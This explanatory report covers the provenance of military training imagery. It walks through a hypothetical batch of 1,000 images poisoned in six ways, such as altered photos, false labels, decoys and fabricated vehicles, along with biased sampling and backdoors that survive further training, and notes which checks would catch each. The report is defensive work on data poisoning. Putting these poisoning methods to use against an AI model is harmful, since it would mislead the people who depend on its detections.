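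Satellite operators can often settle whether a picture has been altered by checking it against their own archives. In SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, Stephen Wood of the satellite company Vantor describes finding one of its pictures that somebody had coloured with AI. The original was black and white because the satellite doesn't record colour, so the colour proved that somebody had changed the file. A developer who had only the coloured copy and didn't know the satellite could easily have accepted it.

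### Official advice and binding rules

The most detailed official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI systems, including defence contractors and the owners of US national security systems.

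It recommends most of the checks above. Developers should get data from authoritative sources, sign the original version, have each person sign the changes they make, and keep an append-only record of the data's history. If they permanently resize, crop or flip an image, they should store the result as a new entry and document the change. The original then stays in the archive with its fingerprint intact, which solves the problem of the resized Navy photograph. Developers should also check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

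The guidance, published before the Nikon flaw was discovered, also recommends Content Credentials but notes that they can't establish whether content is true. The later study of C2PA, which has an NSA co-author, is considerably more sceptical, though it doesn't represent the agency's position.

The advice to accept a picture and its caption from the web only if they appear on many different sites looks weak for military images. Several copies may have one origin, as with the Iranian picture that three photo libraries had received from one French agency. The rule would also reject a real photograph of a rare launcher if it appeared on only one site.

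The other is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples and remove their effect on the model. The agencies limit this to cases with few poisoned samples. It should help against plain mislabelling but may do little against a backdoor, for the reasons given in the earlier comparison of shares and absolute numbers.

All of this is advice, so a developer who ignores it breaks no rule unless a contract or regulation separately requires the same steps. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far armed forces have made any of it compulsory, partly because detailed contract requirements, such as NGA's for Sequoia, may be classified. Russia's new platform checks that uploads are complete and in the right format, but neither check concerns where the data came from.

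### One batch of 1,000 images

Suppose a developer assembles 1,000 images: 400 frames from its own drone crews, 300 satellite images from an operator that signs them, 200 photographs from the web and 100 drone frames from a reseller that won't name its sources. The developer fingerprints each image on arrival and keeps a log.

MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks and defences, lists changed labels, clean-label backdoors and corrupted reference data among the ways to poison a space system's models. The table adds some of the manipulations found in practice. Each row affects ten images, so 60 of the 1,000 are bad.

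| Attack | Fingerprint on arrival | Source's signature | Edit and label log | Independent relabelling | Second sensor or archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image altered in the developer's storage | Caught | Caught | No matching edit | Missed | Perhaps |
| Web photograph altered before upload, label correct | Missed | None to check | Missed | Missed | Only if the original turns up |
| Old web photograph with a false place and date | Missed | None to check | Missed | Missed | Usually caught |
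| Annotator labels a tank in a drone frame "truck" | Missed | None to check | Names the annotator | Usually caught | Perhaps |
| Drone films a decoy, labelled "tank" | Missed | None to check | Missed | Only if an expert recognises it | Perhaps, with heat or radar |
| Reseller adds a vehicle to real footage | Missed | None to check | Missed | Missed | Perhaps, from shadows |

If every check marked "caught" or "usually caught" worked perfectly, the developer would find 30 of the 60 and could repair all of them by restoring the original file or correcting the description or label. Finding the other 30 would depend on luck, expertise or a suitable second picture. The poisoning rate would fall from 6% to 3%, but poisoning succeeded at lower rates than that in some of the experiments described earlier.

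Signing the drone frames would not change this count, because frames showing decoys and frames that an annotator later mislabelled would all have valid signatures.

The ten photographs with a false place and date would do an object detector little harm, since their labels are correct.

Biased sampling, one method in MITRE's list, doesn't fit into the table. If the reseller leaves out every picture of a launcher under camouflage, the model may fail on camouflaged launchers even if every remaining picture is genuine and has a true description and a correct label. No check on single images can detect what a supplier has withheld, but a test set from another source might.

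### Tracing and removal after a discovery

Provenance records are also useful after fake images have entered the dataset. Suppose an analyst notices that a truck in one of the reseller's frames has the wrong shadow. The developer can use the records to find all 100 of the reseller's frames in seconds, instead of searching all 1,000 images for similar fakes. Removing those frames eliminates all ten fakes, including the nine that nobody had noticed, but also discards 90 genuine frames.

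The record has to name the original source as well as the last seller. After news agencies blocked the Iranian supplier SalamPix, a developer whose records named only the photo library Imago could not have told which of its Imago pictures came from SalamPix.

A provenance record also has to cover copies and derived images, since one frame may have been split into tiles, flipped or resized. ESA's traces list the inputs of each processed product, so if someone finds that a satellite image was badly calibrated, users can look up everything derived from it. The same method would work for a poisoned image. However, ESA doesn't track who uses its products, so it can't identify the models trained on that image.

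A model trained on the bad frames may also have suggested false labels to annotators, so the log needs to record the model and version behind each suggestion.

Deleting suspicious images doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Training the model further on clean images may leave a backdoor in place, as tests on traffic-sign detectors showed. It is safer to go back to a version from before the suspicious images were added and train again without them. For a small dataset, this may take hours. If the images were used to pretrain a large general model, the military developer probably can't repeat that training and would have to choose another model.

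The developer can also compare the retrained model with the old one. If the two mostly agree but differ sharply on one type of vehicle, the removed images probably affected how the old model classified that vehicle. Removing legitimate pictures of a rare vehicle would also change the results, so the difference doesn't prove an attack. A developer who doesn't know which supplier to suspect can train one extra model per supplier, each without that supplier's images, and compare them all.

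Poisoned footage is harder to remove once it has been shared. At Avengers Labs, companies train their models on the Ukrainian ministry's own platform, so the ministry could in principle record which frames each model used and warn the companies affected. A company that sells copies of its footage would have to rely on its customers to delete them and retrain their models.

### What provenance costs

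The simplest strict policy is to accept only signed images. In the batch of 1,000, that would leave the 300 satellite images. The developer would lose 650 good images along with 50 bad ones, and a model for a drone would have no drone footage to train on. A more practical policy is to accept unsigned images for training but limit how many come from any one unknown source, and keep them out of the test set.

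Excluding anonymous sources loses more useful imagery in some places than in others. A resident of an occupied town may have the only clear picture of a new vehicle, and may have good reason not to give a name. Young and colleagues point out that people in high-risk situations may be unable or unwilling to use online signing services, and call for secure offline signing.

Signing a picture can endanger the person who signs it. The World Privacy Forum notes that not everyone who creates a picture wants to be identified. C2PA lets users remove some sensitive data and asks companies to make participation voluntary, but a company's product may work differently. If Russian intelligence obtained an archive linking each picture from occupied territory to a contributor, a place and a time, it could find the people who took the pictures. Drone crews face a similar risk if the records contain their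 launch positions.

Stronger technical proof of a photograph's origin can require people to reveal more. Apple's servers need the raw picture to develop it, and Apple receives the sensor's identifier and some of the photograph's metadata. Apple says it can't see the picture. Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of the system to test whether the published safeguards guarantee this. They ran two approved server programs that returned identical JPEGs and passed the same checks. One program secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which they could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the picture almost perfectly. They did not test Apple's real servers and do not accuse Apple of keeping anything. But a soldier or an informant who used such a service would have to trust the company that ran it.
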